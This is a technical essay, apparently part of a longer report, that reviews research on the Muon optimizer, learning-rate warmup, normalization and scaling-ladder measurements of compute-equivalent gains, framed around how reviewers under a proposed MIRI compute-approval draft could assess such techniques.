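A singular value of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1. Five rounds are too few for very small values, and one that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* that researchers know little about how these values behave during training, although leading open models already rely on the method.

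In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens. The weights kept growing until values inside the network were too large for the number format to store precisely. The researchers solved this by adding AdamW's weight decay. They also adjusted the size of each update to the shape of its matrix, because updates are otherwise too small for large matrices and too large for small ones. The test that showed the benefit of weight decay trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, so MIRI's draft would have allowed it without approval.

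### How much compute Muon saves

Liu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimizer. They estimated that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's training FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. They also trained a model with 2.2 billion active parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens, once with each optimizer. The Muon version scored 37.2 on a programming test against 29.3 for the AdamW version, and 19.8 against 16.1 on competition mathematics. The two scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, 60.4 and 60.2, and the AdamW version did better on one reasoning test.

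*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from Essential AI, gives a much smaller figure. With models of up to 4 billion parameters, Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, roughly a 1.1 to 1.2 times gain in efficiency. The advantage held or grew with larger batches, which is useful for developers who want to spread a run over more chips.

Moonshot AI compared whole families of models while Essential AI compared the progress of individual ones, so they measured somewhat different things. The bigger reason for caution is that loss falls very slowly as compute grows. On Moonshot AI's fitted curves, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4%, so an optimizer that achieves a 4% lower loss is credited with halving the compute. A slightly badly tuned AdamW baseline would produce much the same figure. Moonshot AI did search for good AdamW settings,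 which reduces that risk. Ranganath warns that gains reported for new optimizers may shrink in fairer or larger tests.

A reviewer applying MIRI's November wording to Muon would face this uncertainty. At Epoch AI's rate of growth in training compute, a 1.9-fold gain equals about five months of growth and a 1.15-fold gain about one month. The larger gain might count as a "dramatic" reduction in compute, but the smaller one almost certainly wouldn't.

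Later comparisons also conflict. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a report from the chip company Nvidia, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) matched the optimizers' typical update sizes to make the comparison fair. Muon and SOAP, a more elaborate method that also works on matrices, consistently beat AdamW in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026), however, reports that Muon did not consistently outperform Adam in controlled experiments. The Nvidia result probably deserves more weight for large models because its runs were much closer to that scale.

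Counting tokens or FLOP can also leave out the time the optimizer itself takes. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon with AdamW on a single GPU, using two small language models and two image tasks. They gave each optimizer 23 tuning attempts and repeated the final runs five times. With equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW was ahead by 3.4 to 7.0% on language.

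Muon lost on time because its calculations took up 56 to 70% of the training time, compared with 6 to 9% for AdamW. The time an optimizer step takes depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of tokens in the batch, so a slow optimizer takes up a larger share of training time when batches are small. Akhtar and colleagues used about 4,000 tokens per step. Moonshot AI used about 17 million at the start of its Moonlight training run and about 34 million for most of it, and its researchers put the optimizer's usual share of the time at 1 to 3%. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their timing results to larger models or faster software.

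The tuning results are more favorable to AdamW. With one setting picked at random from the 23, AdamW's expected score was 7.5% worse than its best, while Muon's was 13.7% worse. Kingma and Ba's claim that Adam needs little tuning still seems to hold when Adam is compared with its strongest competitor.

### Muon in large models

Moonshot AI used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens (about 8 × 10^22 FLOP). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reports that the company then used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and that GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 were also trained with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports the same of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. All of these models are Chinese, while Microsoft AI chose AdamW for its own trillion-parameter model. Muon is now a standard option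 in PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks.

Switching optimizers partway through training can make a model perform worse. Qu and colleagues trained two copies of a 561-million-parameter model, one with Adam and one with Muon, then trained both further on new text. Each copy did best when it kept its original optimizer. The effect was larger in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had used Adam. After further training on mathematics, it answered 61.7% of test problems correctly with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on. Most freely available models were trained with optimizers from the Adam family, so people who adapt them have a reason to keep using that family.

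Muon's success is weak evidence that researchers could have done without Adam in 2014. Developers normally use AdamW alongside Muon for the parameters that Muon doesn't handle, such as those in the normalization layers and the table that turns tokens into numbers. In the small language models that Akhtar and colleagues tested, AdamW updated more than half of the parameters. Moonshot AI also added AdamW's weight decay to Muon and scaled Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's. Shampoo, an earlier and more complicated relative of Muon, dates from 2018, when transformers were already using Adam.

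## Learning-rate warmup and how the four techniques depend on one another

Warmup is the smallest of the four techniques. It changes only the learning rate during the first part of training and adds no component to the finished model. Its importance has also varied the most, depending on which other techniques the network used. It was optional in the 2015 paper on residual networks, essential in the first transformers and optional again in some later ones.

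### From a footnote to a method

Kaiming He and colleagues used warmup only because their 110-layer network was slow to start learning. At the full learning rate, it took several passes through the data to do better than random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10's ten categories. They kept the rate at a tenth of its normal value until the error on the training images fell below 80%, which took roughly one pass.

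Goyal and colleagues needed much larger batches to spread a training run over 256 GPUs, and larger batches meant fewer steps. Ninety passes through ImageNet take about 450,000 steps with 256 images per batch but only about 14,000 with 8,192. Each step therefore has to change the weights more, so their rule was to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. With batches 32 times as large, the rate rose from 0.1 to 3.2.

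The rule replaces 32 short steps with one long one. Each short step uses a gradient measured where the previous step ended, but the long step uses only gradients measured at the starting point. The results are roughly the same if the gradient hardly changes over the 32 steps. Early in training it changes quickly, so the researchers kept the learning rate low at first.

They tried two kinds of warmup. Constant warmup, the 2015 method, held the learning rate at 0.1 for five passes through the data and then jumped to 3.2. Gradual warmup also started at 0.1 but added about 0.004 at every step, reaching 3.2 after five passes. The table gives the average error of a 50-layer residual network over five runs.

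| Batch size | Learning rate | Warmup | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | none | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | constant | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | gradual | 23.74% |

Constant warmup did worse than no warmup. The sudden jump in the learning rate made the training error spike, and the network never fully recovered. Someone who tested the 2015 paper's method at this scale would have concluded that it was harmful.

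Most of the improvement came from the higher learning rate, and gradual warmup removed most of the remaining gap. The method didn't reduce compute, because every run processed the same number of images and used about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, but it cut training time from 29 hours to one. Errors rose with batches larger than 8,192, and training diverged with batches larger than 65,536.

Training with large batches also depended on normalization. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that the scaling rule works much better in networks with batch normalization. AlexNet, an older design without it, was hard to train with batches above about 2,000 because it diverged at the higher learning rates.

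### The transformer's schedule

Warmup also appeared in the first transformer, which its designers published in the same month as Goyal's paper. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives this formula for the learning rate at step *s*:

$$\eta_s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \cdot \min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}},\ \frac{s}{W^{1.5}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token, and *W* is the number of warmup steps, which the designers set to 4,000. The second expression in the brackets is smaller at first, so the rate rises in a straight line. The two expressions are equal at step *W*, and after that the rate falls with the square root of the step number. The peak is therefore

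$$\eta_{max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d\,W}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{512 \times 4000}} \approx 0.0007$$

for a width of 512. This is a little below Adam's default of 0.001. The first step uses one four-thousandth of the peak, and by step 16,000 the rate is back down to half of it. Because *W* also appears in the formula for the peak, a longer warmup automatically means a lower peak. The designers did not explain in their description of the optimizer why they wanted a warmup.

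A review regime that held back Goyal's paper in June 2017 would hardly have kept warmup from the people building transformers, who were already using it. The basic idea had been public since December 2015.

### Why large early steps do harm

Without warmup, the original transformer barely learns. Researchers agreed on that by 2019 but disagreed about the cause.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, attributed the need for warmup to Adam. At the first step, Adam estimates a gradient's typical size from a single batch, so a parameter whose gradient is almost entirely noise moves by the full learning rate, as far as one with a clear slope. Later in training, the noisy gradients mostly cancel out in Adam's running average, and the same parameter hardly moves. The researchers calculated that the variance of Adam's scaling factor is over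 100 times larger with 5 samples than with 500.

They tested this on a transformer that translated German into English. Its training loss settled at around 10 without warmup and below 3 with it. They then kept the model's parameters fixed for 2,000 steps and updated only the average of the squared gradients. After that, the model trained properly without warmup. This is fairly strong evidence, since only Adam's estimate of the gradient sizes had improved.

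Their modified optimizer, RAdam, multiplies each step by a correction that depends on how many gradients Adam has averaged. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the correction is about 0.05 at step 10, 0.22 at step 100 and 0.65 at step 1,000. RAdam reached a BLEU score of 34.76 on the translation task, against 34.66 for Adam with warmup. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Other researchers soon pointed out that a correction starting near zero and climbing toward one is itself a kind of warmup, though RAdam removed the need to choose its length by hand.

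In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the same translation task and attributed the need for warmup to the position of the normalization layers.

| Normalization | Optimizer | Peak learning rate | Warmup steps | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| post-norm | Adam | 0.0005 or 0.001 | 4,000 | about 34 |
| post-norm | Adam | 0.0005 | 500 | 31.16 |
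| post-norm | Adam | 0.001 | 500 | 2.77 |
| post-norm | Adam | 0.0005 or 0.001 | none | 8.45 |
| post-norm | SGD | 0.001 or 0.005 | none | just above 0 |
| pre-norm | Adam | 0.0005 | none | about 34 |

The SGD result is a problem for the first explanation, because SGD has no average of squared gradients that could be unreliable. Xiong and colleagues traced the trouble to large gradients near the output of a post-norm transformer at the start of training. During backpropagation, a normalization layer divides the gradient by the size of its input values. In a pre-norm transformer those values grow as the layers add to them, so the gradient reaching the last layers is about half as large in a model four times as deep. Post-norm resets the values after every addition, which prevents this growth. Its last-layer gradient stayed at about 1.6 in models with 6 to 14 layers in both the encoder and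 the decoder, while in pre-norm models it fell as depth increased.

Pre-norm also allowed higher learning rates. BERT, a language model, diverged at a rate of 0.0003 with post-norm but trained at that rate with pre-norm and no warmup. Xiong and colleagues reported that training was about 40% faster, taking 200,000 fewer steps. The removed warmup was only 10,000 steps long, so most of the gain came from the higher rate.

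However, their explanation fits SGD better than Adam. Large gradients do not by themselves make Adam's steps large, as Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) note in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*. The experiment shows that pre-norm removed the need for warmup on these tasks, but it is less clear that gradient size was the reason.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that for both optimizers, by far the main benefit of warmup is that the network can train at a higher learning rate afterwards without diverging. The curvature of the loss limits how high the rate can go. In the toy example of a one-parameter network, the curvature is 8, so training diverges at any rate above 2/8, or 0.25, which is why a rate of 0.1 worked and 0.3 did not.

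In a real network, the curvature changes as the parameters move. If a step overshoots slightly, the loss jumps, but the parameters often land somewhere flatter, where a higher rate is safe. Raising the rate gradually produces a series of these small overshoots, whereas starting at the full rate can produce one so large that training never recovers. Kalra and Barkeshli also found that the curvature that matters for Adam starts high even with very large batches, so they doubt that too few samples are the main problem.

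*GradInit* (2021) reports that the original post-norm transformer can also train without warmup, with no change to its design, if the starting parameters are chosen well. This matters because, according to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), post-norm usually outperforms pre-norm once training has converged.

### Reducing warmup in language models

Pre-norm language models can still benefit from warmup. Kosson and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a pre-norm model, with about 490,000 tokens per step. Without warmup, the loss fell faster at first but then became higher than with warmup and stayed higher, although the run did not crash.

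They found three reasons why early steps are too large. The first is Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. If a parameter's gradients are pure noise, the first corrected step is about 4.4 times as long as a typical later one, and the tenth is about 1.4 times as long. The second is that early updates are large relative to the small starting weights. The third is that different examples initially push the parameters in much the same direction, so their effects add up instead of partly canceling.

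The researchers changed the optimizer to deal with these problems one at a time. Fixing the length of each update and fixing how far it could turn the weights each narrowed the gap between runs with and without warmup. When they also raised the momentum, the run without warmup did best. They still recommend a short warmup because they tested the changes only on small models.

Warmup has also outlasted the switch from Adam to newer optimizers. Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, studied Muon and Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each parameter's averaged gradient. They assumed that curvature falls as the loss approaches its minimum, which matched their measurements, and worked out the best learning rate. In a simplified version, if Δ is the distance between the current loss and the minimum, the rate is proportional to

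$$\frac{\Delta}{1 + \Delta^2}$$

This is about 0.1 when Δ is 10, 0.5 when Δ is 1, and 0.1 when Δ is 0.1. The rate should therefore rise and then fall, as in the schedule developers had already found by trial and error. A scheduler based on this idea chose the warmup length automatically and did at least as well as the best hand-tuned warmup.

How long warmup should last is still an open question. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained Llama-style models with 60 to 350 million parameters. The shortest warmup that prevented failure was longer for higher learning rates, larger models and smaller batches. The batch-size result seems to conflict with Goyal's work, but Goyal raised the learning rate along with the batch size, so larger batches also meant learning rates more likely to make training fail.

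The best runs warmed up for between 23% and 39% of their 128,000 steps, much longer than the shortest warmups that worked. The proposed explanation is that a very high learning rate reduces error slowly in the directions of greatest curvature. If the rate times the curvature is 1.9, a full-rate step overshoots and leaves 90% of the error on the other side, while a step at half that rate leaves only 5%. A long warmup spends more steps at these intermediate rates, but makes slower progress in the flatter directions.

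Runs with a longer warmup could be worse early on and better later, so a short experiment would have picked the wrong length. But always choosing a warmup of around 1,000 steps left the loss only about 0.014 above the best option. Very roughly 8% more compute would close that gap, based on the curves Moonshot AI fitted for its Muon tests. The largest model had only 350 million parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to much bigger runs.

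### When one technique makes another necessary

The translation results show why it is hard to say whether a single technique is necessary. A transformer with pre-norm and warmup would presumably score about 34. It would still score about 34 without warmup, or with warmup and post-norm. An ablation, which removes or replaces one component to measure its contribution, would therefore suggest that neither choice mattered. With post-norm and no warmup, the score falls to 8.45.

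Either technique protects the model from the same failure, so each looks unnecessary while the other is present. Some benefits, however, require two techniques together. Goyal and colleagues started the learned scale of the last normalization layer in each residual block at zero, so that the block initially passed its input straight through. With batches of 8,192 and gradual warmup, this lowered the error from 24.11% to 23.74%. This method needs both a residual connection and a normalization layer with a learned scale.

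Residual connections usually rely on normalization, and AdamW relies on residual connections in deep transformers. Kalra and Barkeshli expect a transformer to need warmup more if it lacks the final layer normalization.

A reviewer can therefore judge a technique only in combination with the particular techniques used alongside it, and those may change after publication. Warmup was a convenience when it first appeared in a residual network with batch normalization and SGD. Eighteen months later, in a post-norm transformer, the same idea determined whether the model learned at all.

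### All four techniques in GPT-3

By 2020, OpenAI's researchers routinely used the techniques together. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which measured how loss falls as models grow, describes runs of 250,000 steps with Adam and a 3,000-step warmup. Its results at the end of training depended little on the learning-rate schedule.

GPT-3, released that May, had 175 billion parameters in its largest version. It followed GPT-2's design, with residual connections and pre-norm. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI trained every version with Adam, raising the learning rate linearly over the first 375 million tokens, then lowering it to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion tokens. The batch size also grew from 32,000 tokens to its full value over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens.

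The full run covered 300 billion tokens, according to *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma* (2021), which reproduced the recipe with a much smaller model. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest version took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, a run of that size would need advance approval.

Warmup took up 0.125% of the tokens. Since the average rate during a linear warmup is half the peak, OpenAI gave up the equivalent of about 0.06% of the run to protect against a failure that could waste a large part of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This helps explain why developers kept warmup after Xiong and colleagues had shown that some pre-norm models train without it. Testing whether a model of this size needed warmup would have taken far more compute than using it.

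OpenAI left warmup out when it trained these models further to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this stage for models of up to 175 billion parameters, which again used Adam and the GPT-3 architecture. The learning rate for the largest model was about 0.000005, less than a hundredth of the original transformer's peak, and training started from already trained parameters.

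## Testing a technique's effect at several scales

Training a GPT-3-sized model twice to test one technique would cost far too much. A reviewer could instead order a scaling ladder, which is a series of smaller runs at increasing budgets. Each budget is run with and without the technique to check whether the benefit grows.

Testing a technique at several scales takes little compute. *ArchSpace* (2026), a proposed system for recording and reviewing research on language model architectures, uses five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, because gains can vary with compute. Running the new design and the baseline once at each budget would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in total. By MIRI's estimate, a cluster of 16 H100 chips could do that in about five hours. Trying six model sizes at every budget would take a little over a day. Every run would stay far below 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's draft starts to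 require approval.

### Reading the gain from loss curves

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If the old method needs *C* FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new method needs *C*/*f(C)* FLOP, then *f(C)* is the gain at that budget. A technique is scale-invariant if *f(C)* is the same at every budget, and scale-dependent otherwise.

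On a graph of loss against compute on a logarithmic scale, the gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves at a given loss. The vertical distance is a poor guide because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small vertical gap can correspond to a large horizontal one.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network that it replaced. They trained each design at many sizes and fitted the best loss at each budget with

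$$L(C) = 1.9 + A\, C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls. For the LSTM, *A* is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For a modern transformer, *A* is 86.2 and α is 0.093, so its loss falls faster.

With 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM's loss is 5.26, which is 39.7 × (10^16)^−0.067, or 3.36, above the floor. The transformer's curve reaches 5.26 at about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so the gain is about a factor of 7 in compute. The same calculation gives larger gains at larger budgets.

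| LSTM's compute | LSTM's loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^17 | 4.78 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |

Solving the two fitted equations for the gain gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_{old}}{A_{new}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{new}} C^{\,1 - \alpha_{old}/\alpha_{new}}$$

Here the exponent of *C* is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the old and new methods had the same α, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

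Extending the lines to 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft, gives a gain of about 1,200, but this figure is not very reliable. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest LSTM run probably used about 10^17 FLOP, so even the last row of the table goes beyond the data. One of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates put the total gain from all the innovations they considered at 3,360 by 2023. When they made the difference between the two values of α 25% larger or smaller, without changing the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. A ladder like this one can show that a gain is growing, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the gain will become.

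Small errors in the loss also matter. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used a fuller ladder of 35 runs per architecture, with five amounts of training data for each of seven model sizes. Its fitted curves matched the measured losses to within 1% on average. On the transformer curve above, a 1% error in a loss of 4.7 would change the estimated gain by about 20%. That would matter little for a gain of 26 but could change the conclusion about a gain of 1.2.

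### Adam, normalization and warmup on the ladder

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on web text. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a type from 2017.

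The experiments measured individual techniques on a single transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. Reaching it took the standard model around 10^15 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the 152-layer image network of 2015.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
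| Post-norm to pre-norm, both with RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| Layer normalization to RMSNorm, both pre-norm | 1.09 |
| Older to newer way of encoding word order | 1.44 |
| Older to newer nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| One learning-rate schedule to another | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gap between Adam and SGD changes with size and found little difference in α between the two. They tested the other techniques together rather than one at a time, by building an older-style transformer with post-norm, the original schedule, and the older nonlinear function and encoding of word order. Its α was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. By the formula above, the modern package has a gain of about 1.1 at 10^16 FLOP and 1.3 at 10^18. They reasonably call that nearly scale-invariant, although extending the same lines to 10^24 FLOP would give a gain of about 2.4.

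Multiplying separately measured gains overstated the combined gain. The individual gains of the modern package multiply to 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33, or 2.7 when the researchers compared individual training curves instead of fitted ones. With the switch from the LSTM included, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. The researchers' explanation is that an old component works worse in a modern network than in the network it came from, so swapping it in alone exaggerates the progress since then.

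The translation experiments with warmup and pre-norm erred in the opposite direction, because each technique compensated for the absence of the other. A reviewer therefore can't assume that single-component tests consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate an effect. The result does suggest that combining twelve papers' gains of 10% each would probably give less than the 3.1-fold gain calculated by multiplying them.

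The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, have a constant twofold gain over transformers without that feature. For a sequence of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, the gain over those transformers stays the same, but the gain over LSTMs grows 63% a year. A reviewer should therefore compare a new technique with whatever developers would otherwise use, not with a design they abandoned years ago. The baseline also needs careful tuning, as the conflicting estimates of Muon's gain showed.

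### What these measurements leave out

The results for the four techniques are narrower than the table suggests. All three schedules that Gundlach and colleagues compared start with warmup, so the figure of under 5% reflects differences in how the learning rate falls afterwards. Every model had residual connections and some form of normalization. The study therefore gives no estimate of the effect of removing warmup, normalization or residual connections.

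The figure for Adam depends on small batches. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD once the batch exceeded 128 sequences of 128 tokens each. That is about 16,000 tokens per step, the same as in Srećković's billion-parameter SGD run. Even with a smaller batch, SGD was noticeably less stable than AdamW. At the batch sizes large developers use, SGD might never reach the target loss, in which case Adam's gain could not be calculated.

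Gundlach and colleagues mention this problem in their definition. If the old method's loss levels off above the target, no amount of compute would be enough, and the gain is undefined. This is the most important case for an enabling technique, but their comparison excludes it because they chose a target loss that every version can reach. They acknowledge that counting FLOP doesn't measure stability, and that RMSNorm and better schedules saved little compute but made training substantially more stable.

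### Layer normalization at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested a transformer that apparently had no normalization. They wanted to know how far hardware limits could slow AI progress, so they divided techniques into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. They classed layer normalization as compute-independent because it sped up the small networks of 2016 and developers still use it or a close relative. They took its gain, 1.67, from the 2016 experiment on matching pictures with captions.

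They then trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
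| Both, plus faster attention software | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalization helped at both sizes, but the compute it saved fell from 46% in the smaller model to 30% in the larger one. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that layer normalization works in small models than to the claim that its benefit is constant across sizes. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were far from fully trained. The standard version of the larger one normally trains for about 600,000 steps. The two techniques in the compute-dependent group, which reduce the compute that attention needs, did harm in the smaller model. In the larger model they no longer did harm but had not yet produced a benefit.

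The gain from layer normalization shrank as models grew, but this experiment measured the gain only in runs that succeeded. The risk that runs without layer normalization will fail could still rise with scale, so the result doesn't show that the technique hardly matters in very large models.

### A gain that shrinks before it grows

Even a technique that affects only efficiency can mislead a reviewer who tests it at small sizes. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more training tokens. In 2022, the researchers who trained the Chinchilla language model found that model size and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used Chinchilla's fitted loss curve to calculate the gain from switching to the newer rule. Their formula gives these values:

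| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

A reviewer who ran tests from 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP would see the gain disappearing, and tests at the scales used in *ArchSpace* would show almost no gain. The large gains appear only at scales where MIRI's draft requires approval. The old rule is closest to the new one near the sizes OpenAI used to derive it, so its errors were hardest to see there. These values assume that the Chinchilla curve holds at every size, so they are more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

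Researchers also disagree about how often gains change with scale. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that a curve with α fixed at 1/6 closely fits the best losses between about 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. If every method had the same α, new techniques would change only *A*, and a gain measured at one size would hold at every size. But a good fit with a fixed α does not show that LSTMs share it, and the fitted value depends on the training data and the assumed floor. Gundlach and colleagues note that another group, using different data and a different tokenizer, found an α of 0.154 for transformers. That differs from their own transformer value of 0.093 by more than the LSTM's 0.067 does. A ladder is therefore informative only if both methods use the same data and tokenizer.

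### Raising the learning rate in small models

Testing for stability needs a different experiment. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to use less compute to study training failures that other teams had seen only in very large models. They found that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough.

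One of these failures occurs in the attention layers. For each pair of tokens, an attention layer computes a score, called an attention logit, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three scores are ten times larger, the first weight is more than 0.9999, so the token takes almost all its information from one token and the layer can hardly learn. Each score is the product of two lists of numbers that both grow with the layer's learned weights, so doubling those weights can quadruple the score. Developers had encountered this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Their remedy, qk-layernorm, applies layer normalization to both lists before the network multiplies them.

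Wortsman and colleagues trained pre-norm transformers of different sizes with AdamW at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The highest is more than 400 times the original transformer's peak. They summarized the results for each size as the model's learning-rate sensitivity:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\min(\ell(\eta),\, \ell_0) - \ell^*\right]$$

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training and ℓ* is the best loss at any of the rates. The formula averages the gap between each run's loss and ℓ*, and gives a failed run the loss of an untrained model. Suppose the loss before training is 10.4, five runs reach 3.0 and two diverge. The average is two sevenths of 10.4 − 3.0, or about 2.1. A model that trained equally well at every rate would score zero.

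The test works because, without qk-layernorm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. A high rate in a small model therefore produces the same failure as a more ordinary rate in a large one. With qk-layernorm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size, and it rose faster with added layers than with wider ones.

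The experiment also produced some of the best evidence that warmup matters more in larger models. Wortsman and colleagues varied the length of warmup while keeping training at 100,000 steps. Longer warmup reduced loss and sensitivity to the learning rate, most clearly in the larger models, which were unstable at the highest learning rate without it. All the models already had pre-norm and qk-layernorm. A reviewer who relied on the schedule comparison by Gundlach's group would have missed this effect.

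They also found a fault in Adam's default settings. The small constant ε in Adam's update rule is normally 10^−8. If a typical gradient is 10^−6, ε shortens the step by about 1%, but if the gradient is 10^−8, ε cuts the step in half. Gradients shrank as the models and learning rates grew, and in some layers of a model with 4.8 billion parameters they fell to about the size of ε. This is probably related to the shrinking gradients that Xiong and colleagues saw in deeper pre-norm transformers. Lowering ε to 10^−15 repaired the fault and improved the loss. A reviewer could not have found this fault in the experiments from 2014.

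### Predicting a failure

Wortsman and colleagues then used smaller models to predict that a larger one would diverge. They recorded the largest attention score at step 2,000 in models of several sizes and found that every run with a score above 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores at each learning rate and predicted that the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters, would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, with a score close to the predicted one. A full run at that size would have taken about 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

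This is a good result, but it covers one size, one rate and one known kind of failure. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, using 20 random starts per setup and models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They also found a threshold that did not depend on model size, but theirs was about 4,000 because they measured at step 1,000.

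They then kept the learning rate fixed and mixed random tokens into the training text. These runs started to fail at scores of about 1,800, and their scores never reached 4,000, so a reviewer using the threshold for high learning rates would have judged them safe. The same models had not failed in any of 20 runs on clean text. With 70% random tokens every run failed, and qk-layernorm prevented all the failures.

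Chance also has a large effect on whether training fails. In one example, four runs of the same model differed only in their random starting point, and two of them diverged. A 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were random. A reviewer who trained that model once would have an 85% chance of seeing no failure, and one who trained it 20 times would have about a 4% chance. Most papers on training methods report far fewer than 20 runs per setup.

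### Failures that appear late

Some training failures appear only in long runs. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used high learning rates to study what they call time-bomb spikes. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the usual amount for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training, but then the loss in the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered.

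They traced the problem to Adam and to the way computers store numbers. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score. The gradients for these scores always add up to zero across the vocabulary, so an SGD step does not change the average score. Adam rescales each gradient separately, so its steps can change the average. If the gradients for three tokens are −2, 1 and 1, Adam's first step moves one score up and two down by the same amount, and the average falls. Over a long training run, the average can drift far.

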